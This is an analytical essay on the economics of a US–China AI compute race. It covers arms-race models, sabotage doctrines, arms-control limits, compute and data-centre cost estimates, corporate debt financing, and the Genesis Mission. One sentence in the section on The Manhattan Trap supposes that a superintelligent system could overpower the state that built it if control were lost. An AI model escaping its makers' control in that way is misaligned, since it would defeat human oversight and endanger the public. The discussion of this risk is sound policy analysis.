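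Studies of particular pairs of rivals give weaker support. According to Smith, most surveys find little evidence of stable equations of Richardson's type. India and Pakistan were the best case, with a fairly steady pattern of action and reaction from 1962 to 1997. That pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both countries became nuclear powers.

If the average response held between the United States and China, an American compute programme costing 1% of GDP would at first lead China to raise its own spending by a little over half a percent of its GDP. This is a rough guide at best, because the estimates cover whole defence budgets and mostly countries that share a border. A rival might also respond to data centres by buying missiles or submarines instead of compute.

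### Misread rivals

Both models assume that each side knows what the other is doing, but real governments often do not. In the mid-1950s, US Air Force officials warned of a "bomber gap", saying the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range bombers than the United States. After Sputnik, the concern shifted to missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on a "missile gap" in 1960. Neither gap existed. U-2 spy planes found few bombers, and in September 1961, after studying satellite photographs, US intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles. The United States still went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

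The contest model gives a rough idea of the cost of such a mistake. Suppose the prize is worth 10% of GDP, *r* is 1, and a government spends 2.5% of GDP because it thinks its rival is doing the same. If the rival is really spending 0.5%, the government's best reply would have been to spend about 1.7%. The United States would have overspent by about $250 billion, and the rival might start to match that spending if it noticed.

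AI may be easier to misjudge than bombers were. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that nobody can count AI like planes or missiles, that tests of what models can do are imprecise, and that two governments looking at the same evidence will probably disagree about who is ahead. Governments can make a fair guess at a rival's compute from satellite photographs of large data centres, but they can't judge the quality of the models inside that way. Rendall et al. also think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

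Still, alarm about a rival is not always overblown. Before the bomber and missile gaps, the Soviet Union had built an atomic bomb sooner than US officials expected.

### Sabotage in place of spending

A state that fears losing a race could try to stop its rival instead of outspending it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the leading AI powers are already in this situation, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would see a threat to their survival and disable the project, covertly at first and by force if necessary. States would expect this and so would not make the bid.

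If they are right, a crash programme is worth less than its supporters think. If there is an even chance that a rival will disable the project before it succeeds, the expected value of the prize halves, and in the contest with *r* at 1 each side spends 1.25% of GDP instead of 2.5%.

But a government might also spend more to protect what it has built. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that putting a very large data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, or around 1% of US GDP. They think this would be a mistake, and they want states to agree not to do it, just as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 to limit their defences against each other's missiles. They still expect rivalry to be expensive, and they want governments to pay for domestic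 chip factories and drones.

It is uncertain whether mutual sabotage would keep the peace. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, models the United States and China as players who can cooperate or sabotage each other. Cooperation gives the most economic growth, but in the simplest version of the model both choose sabotage. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play or the option of striking first makes the rivalry even less stable. Much depends on what the weaker side expects the leader to do with its advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how a leading state might show that it would not use its AI to dominate others, and so give them less reason to attack early.

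### Does the race defeat itself?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts for the sake of argument the two beliefs that motivate a race: that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. It argues that these same beliefs imply that racing is extremely dangerous. A rival that expects permanent defeat has a reason to attack first. A system able to overpower any army could also overpower the state that built it, if its makers lost control. Even if the makers kept control, the few people in charge would have enough power to end democracy at home.

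They therefore compare the rivalry to a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to race only if the other does. They reject the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In their example, each side gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could be far from perfect and still prevent a race. But the points are only illustrative, and the answer depends heavily on what happens to a state that holds back alone. If that outcome were worth −20 instead of 0, the state would need to be more than 72% sure that its rival would hold back. People who fear domination by a rival above all else would choose a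 number like −20, so the argument is much weaker for them.

Several formal models from 2025 and 2026 address the same trade-off. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), two states choose between pausing and racing, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the states are nearly level and the winner gains a great deal, both race, even if they know it will probably end badly. A pause becomes stable if the states fear catastrophe enough, and less fear is needed when the winner's advantage is smaller.

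*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms but suggests the results may also apply to countries. Each firm pushes its technology forward until the rising risk of disaster outweighs the gain from going further. In one example, the firms split the market according to who is ahead, and a number sets how strongly the split depends on the lead, much as *r* does in the contest. Raising that number from 0 to 1 raises the highest level of technology the race can reach from about 1.0 to 3.5 on the paper's scale.

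Danger does not always stop the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) identifies a "suicide region" in which firms invest as fast as they can even though they expect to end up worse off. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find the same behaviour once the market is large enough. A government could accept the argument of *The Manhattan Trap* and still fund a programme because it does not trust its rival to accept it too.

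### Agreed limits

Since equal efforts cancel out, two rivals could both cut their spending and keep the same odds. In the contest with *r* at 1, halving their spending would save each side 1.25% of GDP, or about $410 billion for the United States. Governments do sometimes make such cuts together. Collier and Hoeffler found that defence spending in 1995–99 was lower than other factors would predict by 0.7 percentage points of GDP, which they attributed to the coordinated cuts after the Cold War.

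Either side can gain by cheating on the limit. If one side keeps to the halved level, the other can raise its spending to about 2.3% of GDP and win 65% of the time, for a net gain of 0.4% of GDP. If *r* is 2, the largest net gain from cheating is 0.7% of GDP. A limit is therefore hardest to keep when both sides think a lead matters most, which is also when it would save the most money.

In a second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh show that rivals find it harder to hold back if each can hide its newest systems for a while before deploying them. A longer delay lets a side that cheats build a bigger lead before the other can react.

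Katzke and Futerman draw on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to confirm compliance often reveal enough to threaten a state's security. Military and civilian AI look much alike, so Katzke and Futerman doubt that a treaty on AI in general could work. They are more hopeful about a limit on the largest training projects, which need enormous data centres that other countries can see from above. Those projects would be harder to spot if developers learned to spread a training run over many smaller sites or to reach the same result with much less compute.

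## How much of national output a frontier AI programme would take

Setting a budget with contest theory requires guessing what the prize is worth. Another way is to add up the costs of chips, buildings and electricity and calculate the total as a share of GDP.

### Keeping and growing a stock of chips

The owner of a large stock of compute pays for two things every year: replacing equipment that has worn out or gone out of date, and adding more. Roughly,

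yearly spending = K(1/L + g)

Maintaining and expanding a stock of compute costs K/L + gK a year, where K is the cost of the whole stock at today's prices, L is its life in years, and g is its annual growth rate. A $1 trillion stock that lasts five years costs $200 billion a year to replace, or 0.6% of US GDP. Expanding it by 50% a year as well raises the annual cost to $700 billion, or 2.1% of GDP.

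The growth rate usually matters more than the lifespan. Shortening the lifespan from five years to three raises the $700 billion to $833 billion, while reducing growth from 50% to 20% lowers it to $400 billion.

Falling chip prices bring these figures down. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If that continues, the same compute will cost 23% less next year, and the $700 billion will fall to about $540 billion. With 50% annual growth in compute, the value of the stock, and therefore the yearly bill, would rise by only about 15% a year. With no growth, the bill would fall by 23% a year.

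A government in a race would not settle for that. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, and tripling a $1 trillion stock in one year would cost about $1.7 trillion, or 5% of US GDP, even with the cheaper chips. Better chips also shorten the useful life of old ones, which may still work but no longer justify their electricity and floor space. Prices can also rise. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly rental price of an AI chip had gone up by about 30% that year, and a very large government order would probably push it up further.

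### Buildings, power and staff

Builders measure a data centre's size by the electrical power it can draw. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that an AI campus drawing one gigawatt (GW) costs about $41 billion. He scales this up from a campus a fifth of that size, which costs $8.2 billion: $5.6 billion for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the data centre itself and $0.4 billion for power infrastructure. At that price, $1 trillion buys a little over 24 GW.

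Buildings last much longer than chips. If the computing equipment lasts five years and everything else lasts twenty, replacement costs about $6.3 billion a year for each gigawatt, and about $150 billion a year for the trillion-dollar stock, instead of $200 billion.

Running 24 GW continuously for a year takes about 214 terawatt-hours of electricity. At an assumed price of 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, that would cost $17 billion, which is small compared with the cost of the chips. But 214 terawatt-hours is about 5% of US electricity generation, so a power shortage could delay a programme even if it could afford the electricity.

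Staff costs are harder to estimate. In Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending in 2025, staff accounted for 15% of the total at the Chinese developer MiniMax and 23% at its competitor Z.ai. At Anthropic the share was at most 30%, a figure that includes some other costs. A programme with a trillion dollars' worth of chips would probably spend a smaller share on staff, since a research team does not have to grow in proportion to its computers. The table assumes 20,000 people at $1 million each.

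| Yearly cost of a $1 trillion stock growing by 50% | Dollars | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing equipment and buildings | $150 billion | 0.5% |
| Adding 50% more, at today's prices | $500 billion | 1.5% |
| Electricity | $17 billion | 0.05% |
| Staff | $20 billion | 0.06% |
| Total | about $690 billion | 2.1% |

The staff figure could be too low. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million on revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. That implies it spent about $8 billion on operating costs other than compute, almost as much as on compute. Some of this surely went on selling to customers, which a government programme would not need to do.

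### Epoch AI's national project

Epoch AI's July 2025 estimate works in the opposite direction, from a budget to the compute it would buy. The project would spend 0.8% of GDP, NASA's share at the peak of Apollo, each year for three years. In 2025, that share was $244 billion.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Three years at $244 billion | $732 billion |
| 80% goes on hardware | $586 billion |
| Chips improve by 30% a year, so later purchases go further | as much compute as $779 billion would buy at 2025 prices |
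| Each dollar buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP a second | 1.7 × 10²² FLOP a second |
| All the chips run for 100 days | 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Chips achieve 40% of their top speed | 5.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Less precise arithmetic doubles the speed | 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

Epoch AI checked this against sales by Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips. It valued the AI training hardware already in the United States at $99 billion, after writing off a quarter of the purchase price for each year of use. If Nvidia's sales to US companies stayed on trend, they would add about $230 billion of hardware a year. By the end of 2027 the country would then have the equivalent of 27 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of compute. Epoch AI calculated that these could carry out a run of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. If the chips ran at 40% of top speed and used the same low-precision arithmetic as in the table, the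 total would be closer to 1.8 × 10²⁹, so the higher figure seems to need more generous assumptions. The headline estimate of 2 × 10²⁹ looks about right.

The check against sales involves no extra government money, because it assumes that chips companies were going to buy anyway are all used for one run. Epoch AI estimated that pooling alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute. Compute had been growing about fourfold a year, so Epoch AI treated this as a one-year gain from consolidation. More recent figures imply a slightly smaller increase. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), five leading developers together used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025, including 1.7 million used by OpenAI, the largest user. Merging all five would have multiplied OpenAI's compute by 3.5.

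The full gain of about two years is measured against an earlier Epoch AI study, which examined whether compute could keep growing fourfold a year, reaching a training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP at the end of the decade. The national project would reach that scale, or close to it, by the end of 2027.

The power estimate is the weakest part. Epoch AI estimated that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 GW, somewhat more than New York City uses on average. But OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 GW for 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At that rate, 27 million would need about 29 GW. Even if chips became 40% more energy-efficient each year, as Epoch AI assumed, they would need about 15 GW at the end of 2027. At Van Nieuwerburgh's price per gigawatt, the $732 billion budget would buy a similar amount, about 18 GW. Part of the discrepancy is probably because Epoch AI scaled the power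 down to match the 40% utilisation, but chips still draw a lot of power while they wait for data.

This weakens the conclusion that power would not hold the project back. Epoch AI had pointed to the 8.8 GW of new gas-fired capacity that companies planned to install in 2027, and estimated that generating capacity for the project would cost only about $8 billion. The planned gas capacity would cover a demand of 7.4 GW but not one of 15 GW.

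Epoch AI also acknowledged that it had assumed ample investment and political support, and had left out the effect of so much extra demand on chip prices. If those prices rose by 30%, the run would shrink from 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP to about 0.9 × 10²⁹. A war over Taiwan might also cut off the supply of chips when a government most wanted the project.

### The trillion-dollar cluster

Aschenbrenner had made a bolder projection a year earlier in *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, part of *Situational Awareness*. He assumed that the compute in the largest training cluster, a group of chips that can work together on one model, would keep growing about tenfold every two years. He expected total investment in AI to grow more slowly, doubling each year.

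| Year | Cost of the largest cluster | Its power | World AI investment that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | billions | 0.1 GW | $150 billion |
| 2026 | tens of billions | 1 GW | $500 billion |
| 2028 | hundreds of billions | 10 GW | $2 trillion |
| 2030 | over $1 trillion | 100 GW | $8 trillion |

*Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, projects a 2030 cluster with 10,000 times the compute of the one that trained GPT-4, which it estimates cost about $500 million. At the same price per unit of compute, the 2030 cluster would cost $5 trillion. The essay's estimate is $1 trillion because it assumes that a dollar will buy about 35% more compute each year.

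Aschenbrenner's cost estimate of $1 trillion has held up better than his power estimate of 100 GW. At $41 billion a gigawatt, 100 GW would cost $4.1 trillion. But he assumed that each H100-equivalent would still need a kilowatt in 2030. If energy efficiency improves by 40% a year from OpenAI's level at the end of 2025, his 100 million H100-equivalents would need only about 20 GW by the end of 2030. That would cost a little over $800 billion, provided a gigawatt of newer chips costs no more than a gigawatt of today's.

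A trillion-dollar cluster built over three years would take about 1% of today's GDP a year, and replacing it afterwards would take about half that each year. Aschenbrenner thought that a cluster costing $100 billion or less would probably be enough for AGI, and that the trillion-dollar one might be for superintelligence.

His figures for total investment have so far been too low. He expected $500 billion in 2026 and thought investment could reach $1 trillion a year by 2027, whereas Epoch AI expected spending to approach a yearly rate of $1 trillion during 2026. The largest cloud companies have been increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year. At that pace, $1 trillion in 2026 would become more than $8 trillion in 2030, as in the last row of his table. That is about a quarter of today's US GDP, though the spending would be worldwide. Epoch AI sees no guarantee that growth will stay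 this fast after 2026.

### GATE and the case for spending far more

Aschenbrenner extended trends, whereas Epoch AI's economic model GATE calculates how much the world ought to spend, and its figure is vastly larger. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes a "social planner" who controls all the world's resources and divides output between consumption, ordinary investment, chips and AI research. More compute allows AI to take over more tasks, which raises output, and the planner puts part of the gain back into compute. The planner aims to maximise the value of everything people consume, now and in the future, with future consumption counting for less.

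*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) estimates that the optimal level of AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24% of world output, under its model's default settings. Actual spending a year later was approaching 1% of world output.

The main reason for such a large sum is the value of human work. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and much of that would go to AI if it could do every job. If full automation were certain to come and worth the whole $50 trillion a year, paying $25 trillion to get it one year sooner would return double the outlay. If the chance of success were only one in ten, the most worth paying for that year would be $5 trillion.

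By default, GATE assumes that the planner has perfect foresight, that enough compute and innovation can eventually automate any task, and that software can replace a worker completely without a robot. Adjustment costs make it expensive to expand chip production very quickly, but the planner still spends enormous sums in the first year.

Epoch AI added two optional settings to its model. One makes the planner ignore much of the benefit that AI research brings to people who did not pay for it. On its own, this barely changes the first year's investment. The other makes the planner face a 50% chance that AI can never automate more than 30% of tasks. With both settings on, investment falls from 24% of world output to about 15%. The high investment figure therefore depends much more on confidence that AI will be able to do nearly everything than on who collects the benefits.

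Potlogea and Ho do not know why real investors spend so much less. They mention fear of regulation or punitive taxes, doubts about robotics, and conformism. They also accept that the model, Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), could be wrong in ways investors can see. That last possibility deserves a good deal of weight, because the same default settings gave world growth of 23% a year in 2027, which they call extremely unlikely, and the investment figure depends on the same expectations. When the team announced the model, they advised against treating its results as precise predictions.

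GATE is still useful for judging whether high spending could be worthwhile, but it is a poor guide to what a government would budget. Its planner has no rival, does not answer to voters, and collects the benefits for the entire world, whereas a US government that paid for the compute would share many of them with other countries. The calculation also leaves out the harm AI might do.

### What companies already spend

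By 2026 US companies were spending a larger share of GDP on AI than the Apollo programme took at its peak, though how much larger depends on which spending is counted.

| Measure | Yearly rate | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| US business investment in computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre shells, third quarter of 2026 | about $820 billion | 2.5% |
| The part of that above the 2009–2024 average share | about $400 billion | 1.2% |
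| Spending on compute clusters by the biggest US technology companies, 2026 | $670 billion | 2% |
| Capital spending by five companies, 2026 | over $800 billion | at least 2.4% |
| Capital spending by six companies, third quarter of 2026 | $1 trillion | 3% |

The first two rows and the last come from *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein 2026). The $670 billion estimate comes from a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper by Phillips Robins and Winter-Levy, and the figure for five companies comes from Van Nieuwerburgh. Klein's six companies are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX. Their capital spending includes data centres abroad, Amazon's warehouses and SpaceX's rockets, so 3% overstates AI investment in the United States. The 2.5% figure for investment is also too high, because it includes the kind of office computers that businesses were buying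 long before ChatGPT. The excess over the earlier average, 1.2% of GDP, is a cautious estimate of what the boom has added. It is still about one and a half times NASA's share of GDP at the peak of Apollo, which was 0.8%.

Apricitas' *America's $1T AI Gamble* also ranks the boom far above the Manhattan Project and Apollo, and above the peaks of the broadband, electricity and interstate highway build-outs. Van Nieuwerburgh expects further growth, projecting 183 GW of new US data-centre capacity by 2032. Together with early work on later projects, this would cost $10.3 trillion over eight years, an average of 3.6% of GDP a year. British railway investment in the 1840s was of a similar size, at about 40% of GDP over a decade by Situational Awareness' figures.

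A railway could carry trains for generations, whereas AI chips need replacing within a few years. With the lifespans assumed earlier, maintaining 183 GW of capacity would cost about $1.1 trillion a year at 2026 prices, or 3.5% of today's GDP. Cheaper chips and a larger economy would lower that share by 2032, but the owners would still have a very large bill after the construction boom had ended.

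A government could match NASA's peak share of GDP and still own much less compute than the private sector. At 2026 GDP, Epoch AI's 0.8% is about $264 billion a year, roughly a quarter of what Klein's six companies spend. The 27 million H100-equivalents may soon be unremarkable too. Epoch AI estimated that about 16 million were operating worldwide at the end of 2025 and expected the stock to roughly triple again in 2026, to about 48 million.

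### What "funding AI training" would pay for

Very little of this compute trains any particular model. Companies use much of it for inference, and most of the research compute goes to work that comes before the final training run of a released model, such as testing ideas at small scale, generating synthetic data, and training models they never release.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share of research and development compute spending that went to final training runs at three companies. It was 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. It was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax in the latest periods covered by their stock-market filings. These are rough estimates. Final runs keep chips busier than experiments do, so they probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending.

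OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025. If final training runs still took about a tenth of the research half, they used roughly 5% of the company's compute. OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of that year, so all its final runs together would have used roughly 0.5% to 0.75% of the world total.

The share can change quickly. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though companies had kept building data centres. They therefore had more spare capacity for a very large run if they chose to do one.

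A promise to fund AI training could mean several very different budgets. OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If it divided the money as in earlier years, matching different parts of its effort would cost roughly this much:

| What the government pays for | Yearly cost | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs like OpenAI's | $2.5 billion | under 0.01% |
| All research compute, including those runs | $25 billion | 0.08% |
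| All compute, including inference | $50 billion | 0.15% |
| Epoch AI's national project, at 2026 GDP | $264 billion | 0.8% |

A government would need more than $2.5 billion, because it would first have to work out what to train. It would also struggle to rent one of the world's largest clusters for only a few months. Aschenbrenner wrote that renting the chips to train GPT-4 would have cost about $100 million, while building the cluster cost around $500 million. Developers also need such a cluster for experiments and failed runs.

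Denain and Wu point out that a developer behind the leaders can reproduce a result for a fraction of the original cost by studying published research or training on a leading model's answers. MiniMax's larger share for final runs fits this, but Z.ai's share does not. If copying is that easy, a state that pays for the original experiments may be partly subsidising its rival.

A state could concentrate its compute far more than a company with a billion users can. In Epoch AI's project, every chip would spend 100 days on the same training run. That is only about 5% of the chips' five-year life, or around $40 billion of the $732 billion. The chips could be used the rest of the time for other research or to run the finished model for the armed forces.

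Cotra caps spending on a training run at 1% of GDP. All of OpenAI's final training runs together may have taken only 5% of a year's compute spending. If a single run at Cotra's cap took the same share, total compute spending that year would be 20% of GDP.

Matching one leading company's spending would take 0.15% of GDP, which is still affordable but may not remain so. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion in 2026, about three times what it spent in 2025. If spending tripled again in both 2027 and 2028, it would reach $450 billion a year, or 1.4% of today's GDP.

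## Who pays for compute: companies and states in the United States, China and Europe

As their bills for AI compute have grown, companies have had to borrow as well as spend their profits. A government that wants more compute therefore has to consider how long investors will keep funding it.

### How companies finance the build-out

In the quarter that ended in September 2026, Amazon's business brought in $42.4 billion in cash, and the company spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment. Alphabet, which owns Google, fell $9.1 billion short. Moltzen (2026) gives these figures in *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* and reports that four companies raised $50 billion and €15 billion between 29 October and 5 November.

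Much of the new money comes from bonds. Brill (2026), in *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, puts this year's borrowing at about $99 billion for Amazon, $80 billion for Alphabet, and $25 billion each for Meta and Oracle. The total is about $229 billion, or 0.7% of US GDP. Microsoft was the only major cloud company that issued no debt. Brill manages bonds at the investment firm Invesco, whose funds may hold some of the bonds he describes.

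Meta has sold bonds that run to 2065, and Alphabet has sold one that runs for 100 years (Rijo 2026, *AI's debt bill*). The chips they buy with this money will probably be obsolete within six years, so anyone who holds the bonds to maturity is relying on the companies' future profits.

Companies also arrange for somebody else to borrow. Meta set up a $27 billion venture with the investment firm Blue Owl to pay for its Hyperion campus in Louisiana. IESE Insight, a business-school magazine, puts such financing by the largest cloud companies at roughly $65 billion. Using a much broader measure, the Federal Reserve found that seven companies had $3 trillion of commitments that do not appear as debt on their balance sheets, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, went through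 the companies' filings and found that most of this was their own leases and orders, and only about 4% was guarantees for other companies. Much of the $3 trillion is therefore future spending that the companies have already promised, so adding it to forecasts of their spending would count the same money twice.

Brill expects the big cloud companies to spend about $200 billion more than they take in during 2027, and to return to a surplus by 2029. He is not very worried about this because their debts have grown by $365 billion since the end of 2024 while their yearly earnings have grown by $323 billion. But he measures earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. This leaves out the cost of chips wearing out, so it flatters companies whose largest purchase is chips.

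Brill reports that lenders now want faster repayment, prefer finished data centres to ones still under construction, and demand a higher premium on Oracle's debt. Still, the average premium on bonds from financially sound US companies was below 0.8 percentage points in November, so investors as a group were not yet pulling back.

### When a state would need to pay

While private money is this plentiful, public money may mostly replace it. Suppose companies plan to build $100 billion of data centres and the government offers to pay 5% of the cost. If they build 10% more as a result, the government pays $5.5 billion and gets $10 billion of extra data centres. If they build only 1% more, it pays just over $5 billion for $1 billion of extra data centres.

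The United States in 2026 is probably closer to the second case, because developers are waiting for electricity more than for money. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, quotes a Wall Street analyst as saying that anyone with power for chips will find customers, "whatever the power costs". This weakens the premise that a state must fund AI training to stay ahead. The premise becomes more plausible if investors withdraw, the work has to be secret, or companies refuse military terms.

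If bond investors refused to cover the shortfall that Brill expects in 2027, a government that wanted construction to continue would have to provide about $200 billion, or 0.6% of GDP. That is not far below the $264 billion a year for Epoch AI's national project. But if investors withdrew because demand had fallen, the government could buy existing chips and half-finished data centres at a discount, and would need large sums mainly to keep expanding the stock of compute.

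A government might step in to protect the banks, with no military aim. The largest US bank holding companies have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers and others involved in financing AI, according to *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (EconoTimes, 2026). Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, has said that AI labs will have to ask the government to "nationalise us, please". In *The Next Fannie Mae Is Made of GPUs*, Feeley (2026) takes him to mean that the labs' legal liabilities are too large for any stock market to bear, and extends the argument to the debt behind the data centres. So far investors seem willing to bear both the liabilities and the debt. In September OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

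Secrecy is a better reason for public ownership. The government may want to train a model on classified data, or to keep the finished model away from a company's staff. The Energy Department manages the three fastest machines on the November 2025 TOP500 list of supercomputers, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). The fastest, El Capitan, is at a nuclear-weapons laboratory and draws about 30 megawatts. But the list leaves out most companies' AI clusters, which can be much larger. OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, for example, was running more than 200 megawatts of AI computing by December 2025. To train a frontier model in secret, the government would need new machines or the use of a company's.

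Those machines would have to be separate and well guarded, but the government might not need to own them. Amazon has run a classified cloud for US intelligence agencies since 2014. Ownership matters most if officials do not trust any company to hold the model.

Companies can also turn down military work. In 2018, after its employees protested, Google decided not to renew a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon's Project Maven. The Pentagon found other suppliers and the project continued. A company's refusal would be a much bigger problem if its model were far better than the rest. Even then, the government could try to use a priority rating to put its orders first, which would cost much less than building a rival system.

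### What each form of support costs the budget

Suppose a government wants to support a one-gigawatt campus that costs $41 billion, by Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate. The costs of renting and of state tax breaks below are ten times those for the 100-megawatt site in the Carnegie model. The cost of the loan guarantee is based on a 10% chance of default and a loss of 60% of the loan if that happens.

| Form of support | Cost to the government |
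|---|---|
| Rent the whole campus | about $24 billion in the first year |
| Build and own it | $41 billion, then about $7 billion a year for replacements and electricity |
| Guarantee a $30 billion loan | $1.8 billion on average, $18 billion after a default |
| Buy a 10% stake | $4.1 billion, which it may get back |
| Give typical state tax breaks | about $3.4 billion over the life of the campus |
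| Let the owner write off equipment at once | about $4.7 billion in the first year, which it collects later |
| Pay half the electricity bill | about $350 million a year |

At these prices, two years' rent would cost more than building the campus. But rents fall as chips age, and a tenant can leave. Renting suits a government that does not know how much compute it will need, while owning suits one that can keep the machines busy for years. The Pentagon started small in 2025, with contracts worth up to $200 million each for four AI companies. Its 2027 budget request includes its own AI data centres.

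Guarantees look cheap because US budget rules record only the expected loss when the government makes the promise. A $30 billion guarantee on the terms above would appear in the budget as $1.8 billion. But defaults on AI debt would probably happen together, after demand had fallen and when used chips would sell for little. The budget might record $18 billion for ten such guarantees that end up costing $180 billion. Companies already make similar promises to each other. Cape Fear Advisors reports that Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion at a campus in Ohio in case the tenant cannot pay.

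A stake gives the government a share of any profit, and perhaps some influence over the company. In August 2025 the US government took almost 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants it had already promised. The purchase needed no new vote in Congress. A Senate panel sought more control over such deals by proposing limits on the Pentagon's stakes in private companies, an oversight board and regular briefings, as Williams (2026) reported in *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon's use of ownership stakes in private companies*.

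Immediate write-offs cost the Treasury much more in the early years than they are ultimately worth to companies. About $28 billion of the campus's cost is computing equipment. At the 21% federal tax rate, deducting all of it in the first year cuts the owner's tax that year by $5.9 billion, compared with about $1.2 billion if it deducted only a fifth. The owner then pays more tax in later years because it has no deductions left for that equipment, so its lasting gain is roughly the interest on the delayed tax. In the Carnegie model, losing this benefit would cost a 100-megawatt site only $61 million.

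Cheap land helps even less by itself, because chips and other computing equipment make up about 80% of a data centre's capital cost and have similar prices everywhere. In 2025 the Energy Department offered four of its sites, including Oak Ridge, for private AI data centres. The sites are attractive mainly because they already have power infrastructure and the department can speed up permits.

### The Genesis Mission

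The closest thing to an openly declared American crash programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered on 24 November 2025. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) describes it as a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order put the Energy Department in charge of a platform that would connect government supercomputers, scientific data and AI models. Researchers would use it to train models for particular sciences and to run experiments with AI agents, models that can carry out tasks on their own. The department had 270 days to try to demonstrate a first version.

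The order provided no money, and Trump made its implementation "subject to the availability of appropriations". One year later, about 15 agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the mission, and companies had promised another $2.5 billion in compute, access to models and other help, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Even if the agencies spent all $5 billion in one year, it would be about 0.015% of GDP, or roughly one thirtieth of the Manhattan Project's peak share. Private firms are also subsidising the state, the reverse of what a Manhattan Project would involve.

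So far the mission mostly funds scientific research. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports 297 projects in the first year. Graham (2026) reported in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* that the October announcements included $159 million for more advanced projects and $96 million for early-career researchers. Some projects may have military uses, but the funding is far too small to pay for a frontier training programme like OpenAI's.

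For 2027, the administration requested a larger sum, $1.2 billion, for a new AI and quantum office, mainly to support three AI supercomputers at the Oak Ridge and Argonne laboratories. *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the money would come from funds Congress had approved for hydrogen projects. The same request would cut the Energy Department's Office of Science by 13%, to $7.14 billion, and its biological and environmental research by 54%.

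Whether AI would take money from science depends on how one counts. Zhang traces the $1.2 billion to hydrogen funding, while the House Science Committee describes it as money moved from the Office of Science. By the committee's figures, the science offices and the new AI office together would get $8.38 billion, slightly more than in 2026, but less of it would go to the older fields. In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Zhang (2026) writes that Darío Gil, who leads the Genesis Mission, has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to the mission.

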